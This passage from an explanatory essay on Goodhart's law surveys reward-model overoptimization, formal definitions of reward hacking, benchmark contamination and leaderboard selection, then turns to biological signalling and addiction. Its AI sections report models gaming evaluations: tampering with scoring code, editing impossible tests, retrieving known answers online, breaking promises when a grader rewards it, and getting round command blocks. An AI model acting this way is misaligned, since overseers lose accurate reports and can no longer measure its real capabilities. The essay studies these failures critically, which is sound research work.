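Ordinary bell-curve noise cannot explain the fall, because with such noise, stricter selection would have kept raising the gold score, as it did for the employer. Gao and colleagues therefore think the extremal type is mostly responsible. For example, if longer answers were nearly always better in a reward model's training data, the model would keep rewarding length in answers far longer than any in those data. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, and heavy-tailed errors could also produce a fall.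 They did not expect adversarial effects, because they considered the models too weak to manipulate the scorer.

They also applied pressure through *reinforcement learning*, which repeatedly adjusts a model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The gold score again rose and then fell, this time along the curve *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*). On the narrow reading, this is a clearer case of Goodhart's law than best-of-n. Best-of-n is borderline, like choosing basketball players by height, because it only chooses among the model's ordinary answers. Reinforcement learning changes which answers the model gives, and the score, which was a decent guide to the quality of the old answers, became a worse guide to the new ones because training had optimized for it.

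Later training methods train the chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization still occurs with these methods and fits the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 judged which answers were better.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) concludes from this line of work that the gap between measure and goal widens with pressure and is a property of the proxy, not of "the optimizer's intent". One of Gao and colleagues' results supports this. The gap between the two scores barely changed when they had a model five times as large write the answers. But the method of optimisation made some difference. At the same score on the measure, reinforcement learning at first did worse than best-of-n on the gold standard but reached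 a higher peak. The gap therefore also seems to depend on which answers the optimiser finds.

The gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment leaves out any difference between that model's preferences and what people want. The experiment also used models from the GPT-3 generation, so the general shape of the curves is probably more useful today than the fitted numbers.

### Two definitions of reward hacking

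AI researchers use *reward hacking* for cases in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and *J*(*π*) is the average total reward that policy *π* earns. Two reward functions, such as a proxy and the true one, are *hackable* if there are policies *π* and *π*′ for which

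*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π*′) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π*′)

so that a switch from one policy to the other can raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room has a true value of 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher on it than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less. Adding the bedroom makes the proxy unhackable, because no plan then has a higher proxy score than another but a lower true score.

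This second result depends on the robot having only eight possible plans. If the robot can also act at random, it could clean only the attic half the time and nothing the other half, averaging 0.5 on both scores. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward, so the same proxy becomes hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every random mixture is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. With a finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable proxies exist, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) confirms in a corrected version of the theorem.

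Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that this standard is far too strict to be useful. It also applies to rewards that nobody would have chosen as proxies, such as the exact opposite of the true reward. Their own definition starts from a *base policy*, some ordinary way of behaving, and has two conditions:

- the proxy and the true reward must be positively correlated under the base policy
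- a policy optimised for the proxy must earn less true reward than the base policy does

One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Higher average speed means shorter commutes when people drive normally. But cars trained to maximise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway flowed freely while everyone else waited. The true reward fell from −2,280 under ordinary driving to −57,380.

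The first condition amounts to requiring a working relationship beforehand, so the 2024 definition is closer to the narrow reading of Goodhart's law. Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition is closer to the broad reading, and in one way goes further, because it requires only that optimisation could do harm. Neither definition mentions intent, but they classify the employer's noisy test differently. The test is hackable under the 2022 definition, because a worse applicant can outscore a better one, but not under the 2024 definition, because hiring the top scorers is still better than hiring at random.

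Whether a case counts as reward hacking can depend on the choice of base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues list the health risk score among the harmful real-world effects of reward hacking. But in Obermeyer's study, choosing patients by predicted cost still found far more illness than choosing at random would have. Using the score therefore counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition only if hospitals previously had a better way to choose patients than predicted cost.

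The 2024 definition also suggests a remedy, which is to keep the new behaviour close to the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/*r*) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²)*χ*²))

where *r* is the correlation under the base policy, *χ*² measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old, and each gain is in standard deviations. If *r* is 0.8, the proxy gains 1 and *χ*² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If the same gain on the proxy requires a *χ*² of 4, the bound drops to −0.25 and no longer guarantees any improvement. In the traffic simulation, training with a penalty of this kind raised the true reward to −1,150. Training directly on the true reward, which is impossible in practice, reached −930.

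### Models that recognise the exploit

The AI systems in the early examples of reward hacking had no way to represent what their designers intended. In the best-known example, from 2016, a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect bonus points and never finished the race. Current language models can usually explain what a user wants, but some exploit tests anyway.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 sometimes raised its score by tampering with the scoring code or finding the stored answer. After one such attempt, METR asked the model ten times whether its plan was in line with the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were in line with the user's intention.

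How often this happened depended heavily on the task. METR found exploits in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks, but exploits were more than 43 times as common on another set, where the model could read the entire scoring function. People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knew of only one who cheated in a similar way.

Asking the model to solve the task as intended made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from an institute that campaigns on the dangers of AI, reproduces METR's figures for one task. The model planned an exploit in 80% of runs with the original instructions, in 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and in 95% when METR asked for methods the designer had probably intended. METR ran each version only 20 times, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

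More specific instructions can make models much less likely to exploit faulty tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the automatic tests for programming problems so that they contradicted the written requirements. A model could then pass only by violating the requirements, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. On one set of problems, GPT-5 did this 92% of the time under the loosest instructions. Telling it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test cut the rate to 1%. The same change cut o3's rate from over 85% to 33%.

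The loosest instructions told the model to follow the specification and also pass every test, which was impossible. Someone given those instructions might reasonably guess that the user cared more about the tests, so the high rate under them is weak evidence of gaming. The exploits that continued under the strictest instructions are harder to excuse. On a set of larger, more realistic problems, GPT-5 still passed 54% of the impossible tests under strict instructions. This fell to 9% when the model was allowed to flag the problem for a human and stop.

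### Whether this is gaming

The answers o3 gave METR show that it could often tell its method didn't serve the goal, which is part of what gaming requires. But METR asked only after o3 had produced its plan, so the answers don't show why it chose that method.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the reason. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, an automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. If grading made no difference to the model's behaviour, the two copies should have broken the promise about equally often.

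An early version of o3 broke its promise in 40% of runs after reading that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 24% after reading that it rewarded honesty. A version from late in training did so in 87% and 9% of runs, respectively. Reinforcement learning apparently made the model's behaviour depend much more on what it read about the grader. Neither version had received safety training, so the figures do not show how often the released model would break a promise.

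Højmark and colleagues distinguish this *reward-seeking* from behaving in ways that earn reward. The boat program earned points without representing the scoring system. A reward-seeking model takes account of the grader and may change its behaviour when the grader's preferences seem to change.

Together, these two lines of evidence look much more like gaming than anything in the 2022 experiment. The tail-cutters in Hanoi also knew what officials wanted and responded to what officials paid for. But some exploits probably come from a misreading of the task. According to Rogero, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of the exploits, often presenting them as legitimate problem-solving. That could be a sincere mistake or an excuse, and we can't tell which from the wording alone.

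Thaman also compared DeepSeek-V3, which exploited the tests in 0.6% of cases, with a version given further reinforcement learning, which did so in 13.9%. This fits the idea that training on scores encourages exploits, though it is only one pair of models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that repeats the comparison, warns against combining such rates across studies because "reward hacking" covers several mechanisms. Findings also differ on whether more capable models exploit tests more often.

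The way a score fails affects how to fix it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in what the score rewards from gaps in the environment that let a system bypass the task, though it acknowledges that the two overlap. Using average speed in the traffic simulation is a flaw in the score, and the fix is a better score. A scoring program that the model can edit is a gap in the environment, which can be closed by restricting access. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful exploits almost to zero, but the models also did worse on legitimate problems because they had less information.

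Closing one loophole may not be enough if the model looks for another. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain commands, the team's AI agents tried to get round the block with other commands. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on their assigned evaluations. METR warns that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it could teach it to exploit tests in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests instead using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring and fixing them, which seems safer.

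Exploits also make it harder to measure what the models can do. A model's *time horizon* is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

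### Rebuilding a famous test

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems that developers use to compare AI systems. Developers keep the methods that score well and advertise the results, so a popular benchmark becomes a target even if nobody trains a system on its questions. Researchers can check whether this has distorted the scores by writing new questions with the original method and testing the same systems on them.

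A drop in scores on a new test does not by itself show distortion, because the new questions might be harder. Suppose three systems score 60%, 70% and 80% on the old test. If the new test is just harder, they might score 48%, 59% and 70%, with differences about as large as before. If years of adapting to the old test had inflated the better scores, the systems might instead score 58%, 63% and 66%, because the highest scores would be the most inflated and would fall the most.

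In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers had been competing for most of a decade. Programs that identify the objects in photographs scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test than on the original. But their ranking was nearly the same, and programs that had done better on the old test were ahead by slightly more on the new one. Harder photographs would produce this pattern, and it counts against adaptation to the old test as the main cause of the drop. Adaptation that helped every program equally would also have preserved the ranking, but the older and weaker programs had had less time to benefit from it and still lost at least as much.

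Most of the drop came from a problem like the employer's. Recht and colleagues had matched the new photographs to the old ones partly by how often online workers agreed with their labels. Only a few workers judged each photograph, so some photographs got high agreement by luck and were harder to identify than they seemed. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues corrected for this in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) and found that about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

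ImageNet scores therefore remained a reliable way to rank programs even after years as a target. On the narrow reading, there was little or no Goodhart effect to explain. Anyone who had blamed the drop on overuse and discarded the rankings would have lost good information.

### Arithmetic problems and leaked answers

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. This problem, which AI researchers call *contamination*, was less important for ImageNet.

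*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested whether models had memorised problems from GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. It compared their scores on GSM8k with their scores on GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems designed to match it. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many of the strongest models showed little sign of a drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to drop further. That pattern would not be well explained by the new problems being harder, so some models had probably memorised part of GSM8k.

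Contamination can damage a test whether or not it is a target. A program that collects web pages will pick up an obscure test as readily as a famous one if both are equally available. The scores then become less reliable because somebody published the answers, much as Google's changes to its search page made its flu tracker less reliable. Contamination fits the narrow reading better when developers choose training data to raise their benchmark scores, or when a test's popularity spread its answers across the web. Comparing a famous benchmark with an equally public one that nobody advertises would help separate these causes.

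The latest evidence about programming tests involves several faults. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that developers had widely used to advertise new models. OpenAI staff examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set in February 2026.

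Faulty tests make a model look worse, while memorised solutions make it look better. Leading models scored about 23% on a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, at its release, while similar models scored over 70% on the older test. But its designers deliberately made the problems longer and harder, so, unlike the new ImageNet test, it cannot show how much of the gap came from contamination.

The replacement soon had leaks too. Keeping a test out of the training data does not help much if the model can find the answers during the test. In June 2026, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro problems. According to Rogero, the auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked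 for the answers online, and Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

There is also no dependable way to detect contamination afterwards. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that concluded no existing method works consistently across kinds of contamination. Using new questions that stay private until the test is a more reliable safeguard, though someone has to keep paying for them.

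Landgrebe and Smith put all these failures under Goodhart's law. The flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified don't fit the narrow reading, because they were wrong from the start. Landgrebe and Smith also use the failures to defend their view that machines cannot acquire general intelligence, but that conclusion does not follow from them. Strong models solved the new GSM1k problems about as well as the old ones. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol even when it counted every attempt to cheat as a failure.

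### Choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena provides the clearest evidence that targeting an AI benchmark distorted it. Visitors to the website vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. They also write the questions, so developers cannot train a model on an answer key. Developers still have a reason to target the rankings, because a high place is valuable publicity.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the best score would be about 10 points too high on average. This is the optimizer's curse again, except that the developer makes the choice instead of the person who relies on the score.

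The scores would be noisy even if nobody cared about the ranking, but a company would have little reason to test 27 versions and hide 26 of the results if the published score did not matter. This selective reporting fits the narrow reading of Goodhart's law well, because it happens when the score is a target and it makes the published score a worse guide to a model's quality. It is also gaming if the company knows that the best result is partly luck, though a company can have honest reasons to test many versions before choosing one to release.

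Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed some companies' models to users more often and removed fewer of them, so those companies got more data about what voters liked. They concluded that this encouraged "overfitting to Arena-specific dynamics rather than general model quality". A company with enough of this data could train a model to please the site's voters without making it more useful elsewhere.

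The two distortions need different checks. Fresh votes on the winning version would remove the benefit of luck, because a score inflated by luck should fall on a second try. A version that had adapted to the voters would probably keep its high score, so detecting adaptation would require testing it on different people or tasks.

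## Peacock tails and addiction, where nobody intends anything

In the AI experiments, a score could mislead without anyone gaming it, but people had still chosen it for a purpose. Nobody chose the peacock's tail as a target. John and colleagues, whose article opens with the Hanoi rats, argue that both cases involve the same mechanism. They call it *proxy failure* and find it in government, business, evolution and the brain. They claim that when pursuing a goal depends on optimising an imperfect proxy in a complex system, a pressure arises that pushes the proxy away from the goal. They use "failure" loosely, as in "market failure", to include partial divergence.

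### The theory of proxy failure

In John and colleagues' terms, a *regulator* pursues a *goal* by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to a *proxy*. Neither the regulator nor the agents need to be conscious, but an agent must have more than one way of producing the proxy.

With peacocks, the females are the regulator, the males are the agents, the tail is the proxy and healthy offspring are the goal. A peahen can hardly choose a mate without a proxy, because she cannot see a male's genes or foresee which diseases her chicks will meet.

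The theory has two conditions. The regulator's feedback must depend on the proxy and matter to the agents, and there must be enough ways to raise the proxy without advancing the goal. Red colouring in birds and fish meets both. Many females prefer redder males, and the usual explanation is that carotenoids, the pigments responsible, are a sign of good health. But some male fish can make other red pigments, which may be easier to produce, and some male birds have feather structures that make the same amount of pigment look brighter. Females cannot always tell the difference. If they mate more often with redder males, genes that increase redness will tend to spread, including those unrelated to health.

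John and colleagues think this pressure has limits. Females who choose males for redness that is easy to produce may leave fewer surviving young, so selection acts on the females' preferences too, much as bankruptcy limits how long a company can reward its staff for the wrong things. Some proxies are hard to fake because they are physically tied to the goal. A regulator may also be better off keeping a poor proxy if better information is too hard to get.

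This is sensible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because any proxy's failure can be explained by strong pressure and any proxy's success by something that held the pressure back. The complexity condition also nearly restates what makes a proxy imperfect. John and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested the link between complexity and failure, and that it is unclear what a formal model of the whole mechanism would look like.

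### How choosing changes the next generation

A female's choice of mate affects which males exist in the next generation, so it can make the signal itself less reliable. By contrast, an employer who hires the top scorers on a test does not change the applicants.

Suppose 1% of red males use a low-energy pigment, the rest are red because they are healthy, and the pigment saves its users enough energy to leave 10% more offspring. The ratio of users to non-users among red males then grows by 10% each generation, and after about 48 generations half of all red males use the pigment. Females have followed the same rule throughout, but redness has become a much worse guide to health. If females had ignored colour, males would have gained nothing from the pigment. If one accepts that healthy offspring are the goal, this fits the narrow reading of Goodhart's law, because using redness as a measure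 of health has weakened the link between them.

The same process can operate among people. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) describes a model of science by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath in which laboratories compete on how much they publish. Less rigorous methods produce more papers, and successful laboratories train more of the next generation, who copy their methods. Rigour declines even though no scientist in the model changes methods in response to incentives.

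### Spiders that wrap up rubbish

John and colleagues cite an experiment on the spider *Pisaura mirabilis*. A male courts a female with an insect wrapped in silk, and mates with her while she eats it. Some males wrap something inedible instead. Of 16 gifts taken from males in the wild, 38% contained only the empty shell of an insect or similar prey.

In *Worthless donations*, Albo, Winther and colleagues (2011) ran 20 trials in each of four groups. Males in two groups received flies to wrap, and one of these groups got specially protein-rich flies. Males in the third group could choose from a cotton ball, a dry flower head and a fly that another spider had already eaten. The fourth group received nothing. The table leaves out males in the third group who wrapped nothing.

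| Male's offering | Males that mated | Females that kept the gift afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Edible gift (two groups) | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Worthless gift | 12 of 13 | 1 of 12 |
| No gift | 9 of 20 | – |

A male with a silk parcel could therefore mate almost regardless of its contents. Females did respond once they had tried to eat the contents, and males with worthless gifts had less time to transfer sperm than males with edible ones. This puts them at a disadvantage if the female also mates with others.

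The experiment shows that males can gain from giving worthless gifts, but not that gifts have become less reliable over time, since the researchers supplied the worthless ones. Albo and colleagues detected no harm to the females. Those given worthless gifts had about as many young as those given ordinary flies, and lived about as long. This is weak evidence that the deception is harmless, because the comparison of egg hatching included only eight egg sacs from the worthless-gift group, and all the females were eating flies three times a week, so a hungry female in the wild might lose more.

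Deception seems to have gone further in another gift-giving spider, *Paratrechalea ornata*. Pandulli-Alonso, Quaglia and Albo (2017), in *Females of a gift-giving spider do not trade sex for food gifts*, report that 70% of its gifts in nature are worthless. In their experiment, poorly fed and well-fed females mated about equally often, as one would expect if females do not mate to get a meal. But *Beyond the prey* (Pavón-Peláez, Franco-Trecu and colleagues, 2022) reports that a male still does better with a gift than without one, and that a worthless gift works about as well as an edible one.

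Females may still respond to the parcels because even an inedible one could be a sign of a healthy male. Pavón-Peláez and colleagues found that males put a lot of silk into worthless gifts, and Albo and colleagues note that *Pisaura* males in poor condition struggle to make gifts at all. If so, the parcel has failed as a measure of food but still works as a measure of the mate. Whether to call this proxy failure depends on which goal the biologist has in mind.

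### Crabs with regrown claws

John and colleagues also cite *Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab*, a 2000 paper by Patricia Backwell and others. A male fiddler crab has one huge claw, which can make up 40% of his body mass. He fights with it and waves it at females. If he loses it, he grows another, but the new claw is permanently lighter and weaker. Backwell's team found that males with regrown claws were worse at fighting.

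Reaney and colleagues (2008), including Backwell, studied how regrown claws affect mating in a related species near Darwin, Australia. In their sample, 20 of 269 males (7.4%) had regrown claws. In half an hour, females approached 11 of 77 males with regrown claws and 3 of 86 with original ones. Regrown claws, though weaker, were if anything more attractive from a distance, and Reaney and colleagues conclude that neither sex can tell the two kinds apart by sight.

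The researchers then followed 44 females as they looked for mates. None of the 33 males that mated had a regrown claw. Reaney and colleagues treat this as a significant shortfall, but the numbers are small. At a rate of 7.4%, we would expect only two or three such males among the 33, and chance alone would produce none about 8% of the time.

If the shortfall is real, it is probably because females also inspect a male's burrow, where they will incubate their eggs, before they decide. Males with regrown claws seem to be worse at holding a burrow. In 20 of 27 pairs matched for size, the male with the regrown claw lost his burrow first. The burrow gives the female a second measure that is harder to fake, much as a low-stakes test does for a school system.

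The crab fits the theory less well than the spider does. A regrown claw misleads other crabs, but there is no evidence that it is weak *because* females choose by claw size. The male needs a new claw anyway and presumably cannot grow an exact copy. Selection may have favoured length over strength in regrown claws, which have longer, thinner fingers than original claws of the same length. Without evidence of that, the misleading claw looks more like an accident that makes claw size a noisy measure than a result of using claw size as a measure.

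### How costs can keep a signal honest

Many biologists expect signals to be reliable unless someone shows otherwise. The best-known reason is the *costly signalling* theory associated with Amotz Zahavi. According to this theory, a wasteful signal is informative if it burdens a weak animal more than a strong one.

Suppose a tail of length *s* brings a male a benefit of 4*s* in extra matings and a loss of *s*²/*q* in survival, where *q* is his quality. He does best when 4 = 2*s*/*q*, or *s* = 2*q*. A weak male with a quality of 1 should grow a tail of 2, and a strong male with a quality of 2 should grow a tail of 4. Females can work out a male's quality by halving the length of his tail, even though every male grows the tail that suits him best.

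If females become twice as keen on long tails, the benefit rises to 8*s* and the tails grow to 4 and 8. The tails are now four times the burden but exactly as informative as before. John and colleagues note that some proxies can inflate like this without failing, and think something similar may have happened in human pregnancy. Early on, a mother's body uses a hormone signal to assess whether an embryo is viable, and embryos have evolved to produce their own version of the hormone in what one researcher called "heroic" amounts. The quantity has certainly escalated, but that alone does not show it has become a worse guide to viability.

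The signal fails if a mutation reduces a weak male's cost to *s*²/2, because he will then grow the same tail as a strong male and females can no longer tell them apart. The signal stays honest because growing a tail has a higher cost for weak males than for strong ones, so a high cost is no protection if it is the same for every male. Biologists still disagree about how often the right differences exist. John and colleagues cite two who call Zahavi's principle an "erroneous hypothesis", but decline to take a side.

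Receivers can also limit dishonesty by ignoring signals. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* models plants that falsely signal an attack to their neighbours. This can benefit the signaller for a while, because the neighbours waste resources on defence, but selection then favours plants that ignore the signals. Dishonest signals can persist if they are rare, according to the study. The crabs fit this reasonably well, with 7.4% of claws regrown. The spider *Paratrechalea* does not, unless its worthless gifts are informative in some other way.

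Receivers may also be unable to stop relying on a signal. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher pointed out that a peahen who prefers short tails will tend to have short-tailed sons, whom other peahens will reject. Long tails can therefore persist even if they indicate nothing about health. John and colleagues compare this to Princeton University, which tried to curb grade inflation on its own. Other universities did not follow, students began to rank Princeton lower, and the university dropped the policy.

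Fisher's case is awkward for the theory because the birds behave the same way whichever goal we assign to the peahen. If her goal is healthy offspring, the tail has failed as a proxy, but if it is many grandchildren, the tail is an excellent proxy, because attractive sons will have more young.

### Addiction

The brain has to decide how much time, attention and energy to give each activity. John and colleagues describe dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal each other, as one of the brain's proxies for an activity's value. Bursts of dopamine accompany unexpected rewards and strengthen the brain connections behind the actions that led to them, which makes the person more likely to repeat those actions. Dopamine is linked more closely to wanting something than to enjoying it.

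In addiction, the regulator is the brain circuit that sets priorities among activities, and the agents are the brain's representations of those activities, which compete for resources. The goal is the person's health or wellbeing. Food normally raises dopamine because it is useful, whereas many addictive drugs interfere with the dopamine signal directly. The brain then overvalues the drug, and with repeated use its response to dopamine weakens, so the person needs larger doses and gets less out of everything else. The representations can't intend to game the signal, so if addiction is a case of Goodhart's law, the law doesn't require intent.

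John and colleagues believe they are the first to describe addiction this way. They redescribe known biology and report no new experiment. Their description only partly fits the narrow reading of the law. Dopamine was presumably a decent guide to value beforehand, and the brain's use of it to steer behaviour leads people towards the situations where it misleads them. But the drug breaks the link between dopamine and value chemically, on the first dose, and would do so even if the brain did not learn from the signal.

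Intention may also come from outside the brain. Companies that design products to be habit-forming deliberately exploit the dopamine signal, rather like people who farm rats to collect a bounty on their tails. The difference matters for policy. John and colleagues worry that treating addiction purely as a brain disease draws attention away from its social and economic causes. A government that shares this worry could restrict how companies sell such products as well as pay for treatment.

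### Whether a process without aims can miss a goal

All of this assumes there is a goal to miss. John and colleagues accept that a peahen may not have one in mind, but they hold that biologists can still explain her behaviour efficiently by treating her *as if* she were trying to have healthy offspring.

A commentary published with the article objects that this undermines the project, because words such as "goal" and "agent" are misleading if proxy failure does not depend on intentions. It adds that "failure" is relative, since the same outcome can be a failure for one system and a success for another. Drug use may ruin a person's long-term plans while the dopamine system works as it normally does. Someone who is happy to be addicted might not regard the addiction as a failure.

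The commentary proposes describing proxy failure in terms of *adaptive control*, a branch of engineering for steering systems whose behaviour is uncertain or changing. A controller relies on a signal about its target. Failure occurs when the target also adapts to the controller, changing its state so that the signal comes to reflect what suits the target. A signal that is merely wrong does not count, which would exclude the health risk score and Google's flu tracker. This version is therefore much closer to the narrow reading than John and colleagues' own version is.

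This restriction is useful, but the account still relies on goals, because someone has to say which of the two systems is the controller and what would suit the target. The commentary accepts that the answer depends on the observer's point of view. The restriction also fits addiction awkwardly, because cocaine doesn't adapt to the people who use it.

John and colleagues' example of artificial sweetener illustrates the problem. Sweetness is normally a sign of energy-rich food, but aspartame tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar and so breaks the link between sweetness and calories. This is a failure for a taste system that evolved to find calories, but it is what a person on a diet wants. People can therefore agree that sweetness has become an unreliable measure of calories without agreeing on a goal, though they need a goal to say that something went wrong.

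A signal can probably fail, in a limited sense, even if the process that produced it has no aims. Nobody designed hearts to pump blood, but people say a heart has failed when it stops doing so, because hearts spread by pumping blood. In the same sense, a preference for red males can fail if it spread because it led females to healthy mates and it no longer does. Biologists can test this by comparing the surviving young of females who choose by redness with those of females who don't. But they can't pick the goal after seeing the result, because if the goal could be food, healthy young or attractive sons, almost any signal would be failing at one of them.

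### Whether people have a definite goal either

People may face the same difficulty as animals and brain circuits, even when they think they know what they want. Kaj_Sotala (2020) shared on the forum LessWrong a post by the blogger nostalgebraist about "recursive Goodhart's law". The post argues that to explain why optimising a proxy is bad, we have to say that the results are worse by some standard, but any standard we can write down is itself likely to be a proxy for something else.

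Brendan Long, a commenter, replied that a goal can be definite even if nobody can measure it. Someone who gives to a Covid charity wants fewer people to catch the disease. If the charity instead bribes people not to report cases, it lowers the reported count without achieving that goal, which was clear all along. Kaj_Sotala answered that fewer cases are probably not the final goal either. People want fewer cases so that fewer people die, or so that society does better, and anyone who keeps asking why is likely to arrive at something vague.

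Both points seem right, and Long's is enough for the law. The donor can see that the charity has failed just by preferring fewer real infections to fewer reports of them, without a complete theory of a good society. Similarly, a parent who could not define a good education can see that a child who has only memorised 3:4:5 has not understood Pythagoras's theorem. Braganza argues that stating Goodhart's law requires positing a goal, but that for a public institution the goal can be whatever society has agreed the institution is for.

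Sometimes, though, there is no consistent preference. In the same discussion, David Manheim gave the example of a child in a sweet shop who has one dollar and wants everything. The child will be upset whatever happens, and no measure for choosing a sweet would help. Manheim said the child is just bad at deciding what they want, which isn't really Goodhart's law.

Groups can be in this position even when each member knows what they want. Suppose three councillors rank a park, a library and a road. The first ranks them park, library, road; the second library, road, park; and the third road, park, library. Two of the three prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the road, and two prefer the road to the park. Any score that ranks the projects from best to worst will therefore contradict a majority, even before anybody optimises it. Replacing the score or policing it for cheating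 would not solve this, because the councillors have not yet agreed on what they want it to measure.
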